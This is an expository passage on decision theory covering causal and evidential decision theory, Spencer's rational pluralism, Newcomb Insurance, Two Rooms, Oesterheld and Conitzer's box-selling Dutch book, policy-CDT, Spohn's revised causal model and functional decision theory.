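But a theory that keeps the weak principle by leaving options unranked gives little guidance in self-frustrating decisions. The principle still permits changes to each column, and the right changes turn any self-frustrating choice between two options into the symmetric version of Death in Damascus. In the psychopath button case, pressing and refraining are worth −90 and 0 if Paul presses, and 4 and 0 if he refrains. The changes turn the first column into 0 and 10, and the second into 10 and 0. If the theory ignores the act probabilities and is risk neutral, it therefore can't rank refraining above pressing. People who left CDT because of Egan's case won't want such a theory.

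Schwarz points out that every existing formulation of decision theory gives no answer to some problems, such as those with undefined expected value. But the button case is an ordinary finite decision, and most people think it has an obvious answer. There may be other drawbacks as well. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints. However, that result concerns people who can't rank the outcomes themselves, whereas Paul can rank them.

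### One quantity or several

Most of these theories assume that a single quantity, such as U or V, makes choices rational in every decision. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, calls this view rational monism and rejects it. He thinks CDT is right about Newcomb's problem and wrong about many unstable decisions, and that both can be true if different quantities matter in different decisions.

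Part of his argument uses the Semi-Frustrater, the predictor who foresees only one of the agent's hands. Suppose she should point with her right hand, although pointing to the same box with her left always pays $1 more. If the white box is removed, pointing to the black box with her left hand dominates the only alternative, so she should use her left. The ranking of the two ways of pointing to the black box has reversed, although neither has changed. U and V can't produce this reversal, because they compare two options in the same way whatever other options are available. Solomon uses risk aversion to explain why a causal agent might take the Frustrater's envelope, but it can't explain using the right hand here, because even a very cautious agent prefers an extra dollar in every state.

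Some quantities, including Wedgwood's and Gallow's, depend on the menu. Spencer admits that counterexamples can't refute every theory on which rational choices maximize such a quantity, since one could define a quantity as 1 for every rational option and 0 for every other. So he asks why maximizing a given quantity should make a choice rational.

Spencer's own explanation begins with three boxes. The middle one holds $9. One of the others holds $10 and the other is empty, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The best choice is in fact the box with $10, but the rational choice is the middle one. The actual contents can't guide her, so she should maximize the best quantity that can. Spencer scores a quantity by the actual value she expects if she chooses an option that maximizes it. Among quantities that depend only on her beliefs and desires, none scores higher than U.

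But U can't always guide the agent. A quantity can guide her only if she has stable access to it, meaning that choosing the option that maximizes it wouldn't undermine her knowledge that the option maximizes it. She has stable access to U in Newcomb's problem but not in Death in Damascus, where she needs another quantity.

Spencer's candidates form a series from U to V. In calculating U, the agent holds fixed everything she can't influence, including the forecast. In calculating V, she holds nothing fixed. For a quantity in between, she holds some facts fixed:

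Uⱼ(A) = Σ P(k) · V(A & k)

Here k ranges over the ways those facts might be, and she gives each its unconditional probability, as CDT does. She treats everything else as EDT does. Under Spencer's *U-pluralism*, she uses the quantity closest to U that can guide her. She takes both boxes, doesn't press the button, takes the envelope and pays for Ahmed's coin.

Spencer uses the Meta-Frustrater to show why the agent can't simply switch from U to V. The agent points to one of two boxes with either hand, and using her right hand earns her an extra $5. One of two minions has put $100 in the box he thought she wouldn't point to. One minion is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, whichever hand she uses. A reliable predictor assigned her the more accurate minion if he foresaw that she would use her right hand.

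| Value of pointing with | against the 50% minion | against the 90% minion |
|---|---|---|
| The right hand | 55 | 15 |
| The left hand | 50 | 10 |

EDT recommends using the left hand, because doing so indicates that she faces the weaker minion, which makes it worth about $50, compared with $15 for the right. Spencer thinks this is only managing the news. U can't guide her, because whichever box she points to is probably empty. But if she holds fixed which minion she faces, using her right hand is better by $5 either way. This reasoning combines causal and evidential considerations without the weights that Nozick's average requires.

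Gallow lists Spencer's theory among the stable ones, but its advice can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act. In Spencer's version of the three shells, the first holds $5 if the predictor forecast that she would take it, and otherwise nothing. The other two still hold $9 and $10 only if he forecast one of them. If the agent splits the rest of her probability equally between the other two, she must take the first shell when she is more than about 66% sure that she will. Below that, she must take one of the others, and can expect $9 instead of $5. Spencer thinks this is correct, since someone who is confident that she will take the first shell is also confident that the others are empty.

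The theory also needs a rule for which facts to stop holding fixed first. Spencer tentatively proposes starting with the most recent history. The advice about the Meta-Frustrater then depends on who predicted first. If the minions made their predictions before the predictor assigned one of them, the theory recommends the left hand. Spencer isn't sure this is wrong, but when he thinks the order shouldn't matter, he is inclined to look for a different rule. The order also affects whether the theory satisfies the Sure Thing Principle. If Death decided whether to postpone before he made his forecast, the agent can hold that decision fixed, and the cities tie as the principle requires. If he decided afterwards, the theory ranks Aleppo higher.

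Spencer calls the theory speculative. To support his claim that quantities closer to U score higher, he ran 15,000 random decisions with four options each. The average scores fell from 1 for U to about 0.964 for V. He has no proof that the best available quantity always belongs to his series, and by his own scoring it seems that it doesn't. A possible counterexample is a quantity that matches U everywhere except in the Frustrater's game, where it ranks both boxes equally and above the envelope, whatever the agent expects to do. It can guide her, since choosing a box doesn't change its ranking. It scores 50 in that game, because the boxes contain $100 between them, while the quantity that favors the envelope scores 40. It scores as well as U in every other decision. By Spencer's standard, she should therefore use this quantity and take a box, though he thinks she should take the envelope.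 He could exclude such an artificial quantity, but he would need a reason that doesn't already assume the envelope is the right choice.

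## Stability across a sequence of choices

A decision theory can recommend the same option whatever the agent expects to do and still lead to bad results when she has two choices to make. Her first choice may be evidence about what the predictor forecast, so she may no longer want to follow her plan when she reaches the second.

An agent can approach a sequence of choices in three ways. A *myopic* agent finds the sequence of acts that looks best now and takes its first step, without asking whether she will want to take the next. A *sophisticated* agent works out what she will choose later and takes that as given when she chooses now. A *resolute* agent (Edward McClennen's term) adopts a plan and carries it out, even if she would otherwise choose differently when the time came.

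### Betting on the predictor

Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* contains a two-stage case called Newcomb Insurance. An opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if he forecast that she would take both. The clear box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor forecasts her choice of boxes but not her bet. *When to take one box, when to take two* sets out the total payoffs.

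| | He forecast one box | He forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Both bets are fair if the predictor is right 75% of the time. If he is right 80% of the time, betting on him wins $5 on average and betting against him loses $5 on average, whichever boxes the agent took. So when she has to bet, according to both EDT and CDT she should bet that he was right.

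But whatever he forecast, each package that includes this bet pays $50 less than a package without it. Taking one box and betting on him pays less than taking both boxes and betting against him, and taking both and betting on him pays less than taking one and betting against him.

Let x be the agent's probability that the predictor forecast one box. A myopic causal agent compares only the two undominated packages. Taking one box and betting against the predictor is worth 75, and taking both and betting against him is worth 200x − 25. She therefore takes both boxes if x is above one half and one box if it is below, but when the time comes to bet, she bets on him. A sophisticated causal agent foresees this, so she compares 200x − 75 for taking one box with 25 for taking both. She takes one box if x is above one half and both if it is below, the reverse of what the myopic agent does. Both agents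 end up with a dominated package.

A resolute agent could avoid this, but under CDT her choice between plans is unstable. It is self-frustrating, like the choice between Aleppo and Damascus. If she decides to take both boxes and bet against the predictor, x falls to 0.2, and her plan is worth 15 while the alternative is worth 75. If she decides to take one box and bet against him, x rises to 0.8, and the other plan looks worth 135.

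Ahmed uses the case to answer the complaint that a one-boxer could have done better whatever the predictor did. Here the same complaint applies to someone who follows CDT step by step and, as Ahmed acknowledges, to someone who follows EDT. The EDT follower takes one box and bets on the predictor, which is worth $85 on average, but she would have had $50 more if she had taken both boxes and bet against him. The case therefore suggests that the complaint can't distinguish the two theories, but it doesn't favor EDT.

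Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021), gives a version in which the loss is certain. The clear box holds $10, and the opaque box holds either $50 or a $50 debt. Whatever the predictor forecast, taking both boxes and betting on him loses $15, while taking one box and betting against him gains $25. If a sophisticated causal agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely, taking one box is worth −$25 to her and taking both is worth −$15. She therefore takes both, bets on the predictor, and loses $15, although she could have gained $25 by taking one box and betting against him.

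Spencer sees nothing irrational in this. He compares the agent's earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the predictor is 90% reliable, and each pair gives a package's value to the earlier self, then to the later self.

| | She later bets on him | She later bets against him |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| She takes both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

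The earlier self gains 10 by taking both boxes, and the later self gains 30 by betting on the predictor, whatever the other self chooses. Together these choices lose 15, although both selves would prefer the pair of choices that gains 25.

The earlier and later selves disagree because the choice of boxes is correlated with the forecast. The earlier self gives each forecast a probability of one half, while the later self knows which boxes she took and is 90% sure that the predictor forecast that choice. Spencer's defense is reasonable, since people with different evidence often disagree. But the earlier self already knows how each choice will change her evidence, and Gallow thinks a theory should take this kind of foreseeable evidence into account from the start.

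### Could anyone face this choice?

*When to take one box, when to take two*, from August 2026, argues that Newcomb Insurance couldn't happen outside science fiction. The paper, which defends CDT, accepts that ordinary Newcomb problems could happen. A predictor could sort people by traits such as age and school grades, and forecast each person's choice from what similar people had chosen before. He wouldn't be nearly perfect, but EDT and CDT can disagree even when the predictor is less accurate than that.

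Adding the bet makes this harder because some people's choices become unstable. The paper describes an agent who wants to bet against the predictor and is choosing between the two plans that include this bet. A display shows "1" or "2", and she can press a button to switch it. Her choice becomes final at some moment in the last ten minutes, but she doesn't know which. When the display shows "2", she becomes surer that he forecast both boxes, so taking one looks better and she presses the button. When it shows "1", she has reason to press the button again. She keeps switching back and forth, so the number displayed at the end is effectively random.

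If her final choice is random and she gives each forecast a probability of one half, the forecast is right only half the time. Betting on the predictor is then a bad bet, but the case depends on it being a good one. Putting money in the clear box doesn't solve the problem. If the clear box holds b dollars, her probability that he forecast one box settles at 0.5 − b/200, so he can be right with a probability of at most 0.5 + b/200. That probability is below 75% unless b is at least 50, and when b is above 50, taking one box and betting against him no longer dominates taking both and betting on him.

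According to the paper, a predictor could reliably predict such an agent's choices only by simulating her thoughts in detail. She then couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation. Her choice might therefore determine the forecast, which gives even CDT a reason to take one box. When the simulation is almost perfect, taking one box and betting on the predictor is the only ratifiable package. It is worth nearly $125, and both theories recommend it. However, the paper expresses doubt that even a simulation could be accurate enough when the decision is so unstable.

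This argument applies to people who choose between whole plans. A sophisticated agent knows that she will bet on the predictor, so she has no reason to keep pressing the button. The more she leans towards taking one box, the better that option looks, and the same is true of taking both. A predictor might well detect such a leaning. The paper notes that her decision seems stable, but questions whether a first impression should settle the matter after long reflection. It also argues that we can't ignore the participants who reason in the unstable way, since the case is supposed to test their method. That is fair, but the objection to CDT needs only one kind of causal agent who is predictable and ends up with a dominated package, and the sophisticated agent seems to be that kind.

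### Two Rooms

Spencer doesn't think a sure loss is enough to refute CDT, so his own argument relies on a different case, which he calls Two Rooms (Solomon also calls it Two Doors). An agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 she gets $35. In Room 2 she plays the Frustrater's game, with its $40 envelope and two boxes that hold $100 between them.

Once she is in Room 2, CDT assigns at least one box an expected value of $50 or more, so she will take a box. But while she is outside, she judges that choice like any other future event. She knows the box she takes will probably be empty. If the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, she expects only $7.50 from Room 2, as before, so she chooses Room 1.

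Spencer argues that this violates the Guaranteed Principle. A decision guarantees a sum if the agent knows that a particular option would bring her that sum, and it forces a sum if she knows that every option would. Under this principle, a rational agent who cares only about money always prefers a decision that guarantees a larger sum to one that forces a smaller sum. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35. The principle is based on the idea that a rational person never prefers to have fewer options. She would prefer a room with only the $40 envelope to Room 1, and adding two boxes to that room shouldn't make it worse.

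Extra options can make things worse for someone who expects to choose badly. If a brain lesion would make her take the worst option in Room 2, she should stay out of that room. Spencer says the causal agent is in a similar position. Choosing Room 1 is sensible because she knows she would take a box, and her mistake is being the kind of person who would do so.

The defense that worked for the insurance case fails here because the agent's two selves agree. If each box is equally likely to hold the $100, both selves assign a value of 50 to entering Room 2 and taking a box, 40 to entering Room 2 and taking the envelope, and 35 to entering Room 1. Neither self has a reason to prefer Room 1 to any plan that includes Room 2.

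This argument assumes that the agent's choice of box is predictable, even if she chooses by breaking a tie. If the Frustrater couldn't predict how she would break it, she could expect $50 in Room 2 and would go in. The argument also assumes that she can't commit to a box at the door. If "enter Room 2 and take box A" were a single option that she could choose there, CDT would value the better of the two such options at $50 or more, and she would again go in. Spencer denies that she has such options, because at the door she can only choose a room.

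Solomon replies that a risk-averse causal agent can take the envelope. If she knows that she will, Room 2 is worth $40 to her and she enters it. But the agent in Solomon's model of deliberation ends up only about 85% likely to take the envelope, which gives her about an 87% chance of getting at least $40 in Room 2. If she squares that chance, as she does in his examples, the room is worth about 40 × 0.87², or $30, and she chooses Room 1. To prefer Room 2, she would have to be at least 93% sure of taking the envelope.

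Solomon concedes that causal theorists who think risk aversion is irrational can't use this defense. They can't easily explain away the intuition against Room 1 either, since the $35 and the $40 are both certain. He suggests that they might treat the case as another example of inconsistency over time and argue, as Brian Hedden does, that such inconsistency isn't a serious fault. Or they might adopt a version of CDT that evaluates plans.

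### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In Two Rooms the agent gives up $5 she could have had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who can profit from the agent. The seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Once the agent has paid for a box, her gains and losses are as follows.

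| | The seller predicted box 1 | The seller predicted box 2 | The seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box the agent buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3, so she expects 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying neither. CDT uses her unconditional probabilities for the prediction. At least one box is full whatever the seller predicted, so the two boxes' probabilities of being full add up to at least one, and at least one box has a probability of one half or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50. CDT therefore always recommends buying a box, and an agent who follows it loses 25 cents on average. Once she has paid, she will agree with the seller that her box is probably empty.

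The same scheme can produce a guaranteed loss, known as a *Dutch book*. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a choice before the boxes are offered. If the extra choice came afterwards, as a chance to return a box for a small fee, an agent who foresaw returning the box wouldn't buy it. In their version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The seller hasn't tried to predict whether the agent will accept Monday's offer, and the agent can't bind herself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday.

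A causal agent knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday and should expect to lose 25 cents. She therefore pays the 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's decision, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is Two Rooms with smaller sums, because she could guarantee herself $0 on Tuesday by not buying, while canceling forces a loss of 20 cents. Her reasoning on Monday isn't at fault, since Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday.

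If the agent let an unpredictable coin choose the box, she would find the $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average, but CDT does not require her to use one. It never ranks the coin above both boxes, just as it never ranked Ahmed's coin above both cities. An agent who breaks ties alphabetically follows CDT just as faithfully and still loses money. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the agent toss a coin. CDT would count that effect against tossing it, so the agent would pick a box herself and lose as before. Ratifiability doesn't help either, because without a coin none of the three options is ratifiable. If she buys one box, the other looks better, and if she buys neither, both are probably full.

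Causal theorists could deny that anyone can predict such an agent well enough. *When to take one box, when to take two* raises the possibility that its argument against Newcomb Insurance extends to this case, but leaves the question open. The seller needs very little accuracy, however. If she is right only 55% of the time about which box the agent will buy, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. CDT still values one of the boxes at 5 cents or more above its price, and the agent loses 5.5 cents on average. People can be predicted without simulating their thoughts even in an unstable decision such as rock-paper-scissors, where every move becomes a bad one once the opponent expects it. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had won 61% more often than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds, though few of its opponents were trying to follow CDT.

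Solomon's appeal to risk aversion doesn't solve the agent's problem here. Oesterheld and Conitzer specify that she is risk-neutral, but suppose instead that she weights the $3 by the square of her chance of finding it, and that the seller's errors divide evenly. A box that is 50% likely to be full is then worth 3 × 0.5² − 1 = −0.25 to her, so she declines it. But as she becomes more likely to decline, she becomes more confident that both boxes are full, and buying becomes more attractive again. At equilibrium she is still about 95% likely to buy a box.

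Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. A causal theorist can answer that people who decline usually leave two full boxes behind, and so forgo $2. Two-boxers give the same kind of answer to the objection that they end up poorer than one-boxers, but it is less comfortable here because the buyer could have declined and kept her dollar.

They also suggest a repair. The agent could consider several probability distributions instead of one and judge each option by its expected value under the distribution that is worst for it. If one distribution makes box 1 probably empty and another makes box 2 probably empty, each box has a worst-case value of −$0.25, so she declines both. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because under every distribution taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

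The repair does well in other cases too, if the distributions are the beliefs the agent would have on choosing each option. She then values each option at the lowest entry in its row of the table of conditional values. In the uneven Death in Damascus this gives 4 for Aleppo and 1 for Damascus, so she goes to Aleppo. Paul doesn't press the psychopath button, since pressing has a worst case of −90. But the traveler who can stay at home for a payoff of 2 will stay there, because both cities are worth 0 in the column for staying home. The rule therefore shares one of the main faults of ratifiability. A low value in a single column is enough to rule out an option, even if the agent doesn't intend to choose the option that column supposes.

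### EDT and the comparative rule over time

Under the comparative rule for two options, the agent asks how much better or worse each option would be than the other if she chose it. The rule's advice doesn't depend on what she expects to do, but this doesn't always protect her in a sequence of choices, and in two of these cases the rule does no better than CDT. The table assumes that she is sophisticated and, for CDT in the insurance case, that she starts out thinking the two forecasts equally likely. The results for the comparative rule are calculated from the payoffs.

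| Case | CDT | EDT | Comparative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer's insurance case | Loses $15 for certain | Gains $55 on average | Loses $15 for certain |
| Two Rooms | Gets $35 in Room 1 | Gets $40 in Room 2 | Gets $40 in Room 2 |
| The two boxes for sale | Loses $0.25 on average | Loses nothing | Loses $0.25 on average |
| The same, with Monday's offer | Pays $0.20 | Pays nothing | Pays $0.20 |

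In the insurance case, an agent who takes one box expects to be 70 better off than if she had taken both, given that she will bet on the predictor. If she takes both, she expects to be 90 better off than if she had taken one. The rule therefore requires her to take both, and so to lose $15. CDT, though unstable, at least lets her take one box if she is more than 55% sure the predictor forecast it, so the stable theory leads to the sure loss more reliably in this case.

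The rule also recommends buying one of the seller's boxes. If she buys, she expects to be 25 cents worse off than if she had declined, but if she declines, she expects to have missed at least $1.25, because both boxes are probably full. Gallow's and Podgorski's extensions give the same recommendation, since each box beats declining in a pairwise comparison and, if the seller's errors divide evenly, the boxes tie with each other. In Two Rooms, however, she expects to be $32.50 worse off than with the envelope if she takes a box, and to have missed only $10 if she takes the envelope. The rule therefore recommends the envelope, and she can safely enter Room 2. So whether the rule protects her depends on how much she would expect to have missed by choosing cautiously.

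A weighted average of CDT and EDT doesn't help much either. One of the boxes for sale always has a causal value of at least 0.50 and an evidential value of −0.25, so buying it has a positive average value unless the weight on EDT is at least two thirds. Someone who gave EDT a weight of 5% to account for her intuitions about Newcomb's problem would still buy.

EDT does best in all three cases, but its advice can also change over time. Suppose that both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Before the agent sees the contents, EDT recommends that she commit to taking one box, and even pay to do so. Once she has seen them, it recommends taking both boxes. Skyrms's agent pays a large fee to avoid learning what is in the opaque box, to protect herself against the same change.

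CDT's advice changes similarly in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Until the predictor has examined the agent, committing to one-boxing can still influence what he puts in the box, so CDT recommends it. Oesterheld and Conitzer think both theories can defend these changes, because each responds to an event it treats as relevant. CDT's advice changes when the agent loses her influence over the contents, and EDT's changes when her choice stops being evidence about them. But in the seller's scheme, the only change between Monday and Tuesday is that buying a box goes from being a future choice to a present one.

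In an Alignment Forum post, Abram Demski likewise holds that both theories are inconsistent over time but that only CDT is open to this kind of Dutch book. He isn't sure how much this difference matters. EDT is open to a different kind, which Conitzer published in 2015. It is based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes up without knowing whether she has been woken before.

### Valuing the whole plan

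The causal agent pays on Monday, and chooses Room 1, because she values her present and future acts differently. She uses her unconditional probabilities of the states to value a present act, but her probabilities conditional on the act to value a future one. In 2022 Gerard Rothfus proposed a plan-based version of CDT that removes this discrepancy and satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms. But he also showed that removing the discrepancy isn't enough to satisfy the principle in every case.

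Even in Two Rooms, satisfying the principle may not help the agent much. Suppose she enters Room 2 because she values the plan of taking a box at $50 or more, and then takes one. Nine times out of ten, the box will be empty. The ordinary causal agent knows this about herself and leaves with $35. An agent who enters Room 2 for the boxes also never takes the envelope, which was supposed to make that room the better choice.

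Oesterheld and Conitzer find a similar limit in a proposal they call policy-CDT, under which the agent follows the plan that CDT would have had her commit to at the outset. On Monday she has four plans to choose from: paying to cancel, buying box 1, buying box 2, and refusing everything. Whatever the seller predicted, refusing everything is better than paying to cancel, so she doesn't pay and avoids the certain loss of 20 cents. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday CDT already prefers a plan of buying one of the boxes, which has an expected loss of 25 cents.

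Policy-CDT also needs a rule for when the sequence begins. Suppose that on Thursday the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday the predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. On Thursday, CDT would recommend committing to take one box, since a commitment made then could still influence the scan. If the peppermint decision counts as the first choice in the sequence, policy-CDT therefore recommends taking one box on Saturday. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first choice would come after the scan, and policy-CDT would recommend taking both. It seems implausible that the peppermint decision should change what she ought to do on Saturday.

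The choices in the sequence can also be split between two people. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife receives Monday's offer instead. The couple share a bank account and all their beliefs, and both follow CDT. She knows that her husband would buy a box on Tuesday, so she pays 20 cents to stop him. Their joint account loses the same amount as before, but no single agent could have made a plan on Monday and kept to it.

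## Evaluating the decision procedure instead of the act

Policy-CDT gives different advice about the boxes depending on whether the agent had a peppermint to consider before the predictor scanned her brain. One can avoid this by starting from what the scan detected. If the forecast depended on how she makes decisions, a model that contains only her final act leaves out part of the situation. Spohn models her way of deciding as a mental event with its own effects, while functional decision theory models it as a mathematical function that both she and the predictor compute. Both theories can recommend taking one box.

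### A decision that causes the forecast

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The usual graph of Newcomb's problem has arrows from the act and the forecast to the payoff, but none between the act and the forecast, so a causal theorist treats those two as independent and recommends taking both boxes. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) gives up this view, which he had defended since 1976. He now thinks the two-boxers' complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality sounds "self-pitying".

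Spohn distinguishes the act of taking a box from the decision, which is the combination of beliefs, desires and intention that causes the act. Eells had made the same distinction, but he put an unknown common cause behind both the decision and the forecast, so his agent's self-knowledge led her to take both boxes. Spohn removes the unknown cause and lets the decision itself influence the forecast. In his graph, arrows run from the decision to the act and the forecast, and from the act and the forecast to the payoff. If the decision accounts for all of the predictor's 80% reliability, deciding on one box is worth $800,000 and deciding on both is worth $201,000, even under CDT.

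The idea is easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether she actually drinks. At noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't intend to. Spohn answers that a real decision includes a refusal to reconsider. If she makes such a decision before midnight, it causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the money is worth the illness.

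Spohn still considers himself a causal theorist, and he would let someone in Susan's position smoke. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer in some other way, he thinks a rational person would neither have the desire nor smoke.

Spohn also has to explain how his graph, which includes the decision, fits the usual one, which doesn't. When he deletes a common cause, he normally replaces it with an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one. Here that arrow would run from the forecast to the act. But CDT treats acts as uncaused and deletes every arrow leading into them, so the forecast and the act would no longer be connected and two-boxing would be better again. Spohn therefore makes the arrow run from the act to the forecast. It represents the hidden decision behind both, not backward causation. He argues that an arrow from the act to a later effect of the decision would survive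 the deletion, and that timing alone shouldn't matter. A stricter causal theorist could agree about the timing and delete both arrows, since the act causes neither effect.

If the agent's real options are decisions, as Bales holds, she doesn't need the exception. But she must have decided before the predictor made his forecast, and in the usual story she starts deliberating only when she is standing in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as someone may always have believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and the weakness is serious, because someone who finds that she really is undecided has no earlier decision to discover, and a decision she makes now can't have caused yesterday's forecast. *Unboxing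 the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn by supporting one-boxing in a different way, adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

### The output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, doesn't require an early decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) gives a shorter version. FDT treats an agent as carrying out a decision function, which takes her beliefs, values and observations and returns an act. A function gives the same output for the same input wherever someone computes it, so if the predictor computes hers, his result must match her own, although neither causes the other.

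The agent therefore asks what would follow if her function had a different output. Write F for that output and do(F = A) for setting it to A, changing everything that depends on it and leaving the rest alone. FDT recommends the act with the highest value of

U(A) = Σ P(S | do(F = A)) · v(A, S)

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the function is at the top, with arrows to the act and the forecast. The forecast has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act both have arrows to the payoff. The graph closely resembles Spohn's, except that the top node is a function rather than an event. A function has no date, so its output can determine a forecast that the predictor made before the agent was born. Levinstein and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

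FDT often agrees with EDT, but it disregards correlations that don't depend on the agent's decision function. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both boxes, because the output of her decision function doesn't affect the prediction.

The two theories also disagree about a letter from an honest blackmailer who predicts well. The agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows whether the rumor is true. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and he predicts she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and he predicts she won't pay. EDT recommends paying because, once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that there are no termites. But her decision function doesn't affect whether there are termites.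 If the probability of termites is t, refusing is worth −$1,000,000t and paying is worth $1,000 less, so FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

### Death, the button and the lesion

Levinstein and Soares apply functional decision theory (FDT) to the unstable cases. In their version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death always predicts correctly where the agent will go. If her decision function returned "Aleppo", Death would be there and she would also lose a dollar, so an agent who follows FDT stays in Damascus. A causal agent ends her deliberation with a 49.95% chance of paying for the trip. In Ahmed's case, a follower of FDT buys the coin, because going to either city without it is worth 0 to her.

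In Death on Olympus, the agent can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, an option that is worse than going to either city no matter where Death is. If she dies there, she will talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

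CDT rules out climbing Olympus because both cities dominate it. FDT recommends the climb. Death will be wherever the agent's decision function sends her, so under FDT either city brings 0 and Olympus brings 500. EDT also recommends climbing. Levinstein and Soares think every standard version of CDT gets this wrong, with Spohn's theory as the one possible exception.

The comparative rule agrees with CDT here. Someone in Aleppo expects to be 1 better off than on Olympus, and someone on Olympus expects to be 500 worse off than in Aleppo, so each city beats Olympus by a total of 501. A committed two-boxer will probably accept this, but the case is less comfortable for her than Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing still looks best once she has chosen it, whereas someone who goes to either city will wish that she had gone to the other.

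In the psychopath button case, Levinstein and Soares treat psychopathy as a disposition to act in certain ways. The agent's function then determines both whether she would press the button and whether she is a psychopath. If it returned "press", she would be a psychopath and would die, so she refrains. Unlike Joyce's causal agent, she has no remaining inclination to press.

They treat Murder Lesion differently. In their version, 20% of people have the lesion, a hit is worth 10 and a miss −30. The lesion can't change what a fixed function returns for a given input, so it must sometimes bypass the function. On one way of filling in the details, each person has a built-in tendency either to shoot or to refrain. The lesion affects which tendency she has, and with probability y that tendency overrides her reasoning. Otherwise she does what FDT recommends. When her reasoning is in control, her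 choice isn't evidence of the lesion, and shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Her reasoning is in control with probability 1 − y, so a recommendation to shoot adds 2 − 2y, and FDT recommends shooting.

This result is surprising for a theory whose defenders recommend it for its success. They criticize causal agents for sometimes shooting when nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion, but their own agent shoots whenever her reasoning is in control. They reply that if people who shoot do worse on average, this is due to factors outside the function's control, but two-boxers give the same explanation for finding the box empty.

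FDT gives different verdicts on the button and the lesion because the two cases are modeled with different graphs. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that the button could also be modeled like the lesion, with psychopathy bypassing the agent's reasoning. Under FDT, with the payoffs used earlier for Paul (−95 and 5), he should then press if fewer than 5% of people were psychopaths. FDT's advice about Egan's case is therefore stable only once someone has decided what kind of trait psychopathy is.

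### Wishing for a different rule

An earlier argument for this approach concerns *reflective consistency*, the requirement that an agent should not wish to replace her own decision rule. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) presents a forerunner of FDT that also treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky argues that EDT or CDT agents who could modify themselves would choose to imitate his theory in a large class of problems.

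The argument relies on a difference between Newcomb's problem and the medical cases. Suppose a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, while gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A causal agent has no reason to resolve in advance to give up gum, but under CDT she should commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her. Yudkowsky concludes that the two kinds of case differ in structure, contrary to what Gibbard and Harper said.

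This argument is effective because it judges CDT by CDT's own standard. But it gives the causal agent no reason to change how she responds to a prediction that has already been made. She would adopt a rule of taking one box if the predictor examines her after she adopts the rule, and both boxes if he examined her before. An agent who follows FDT would take one box in either case.

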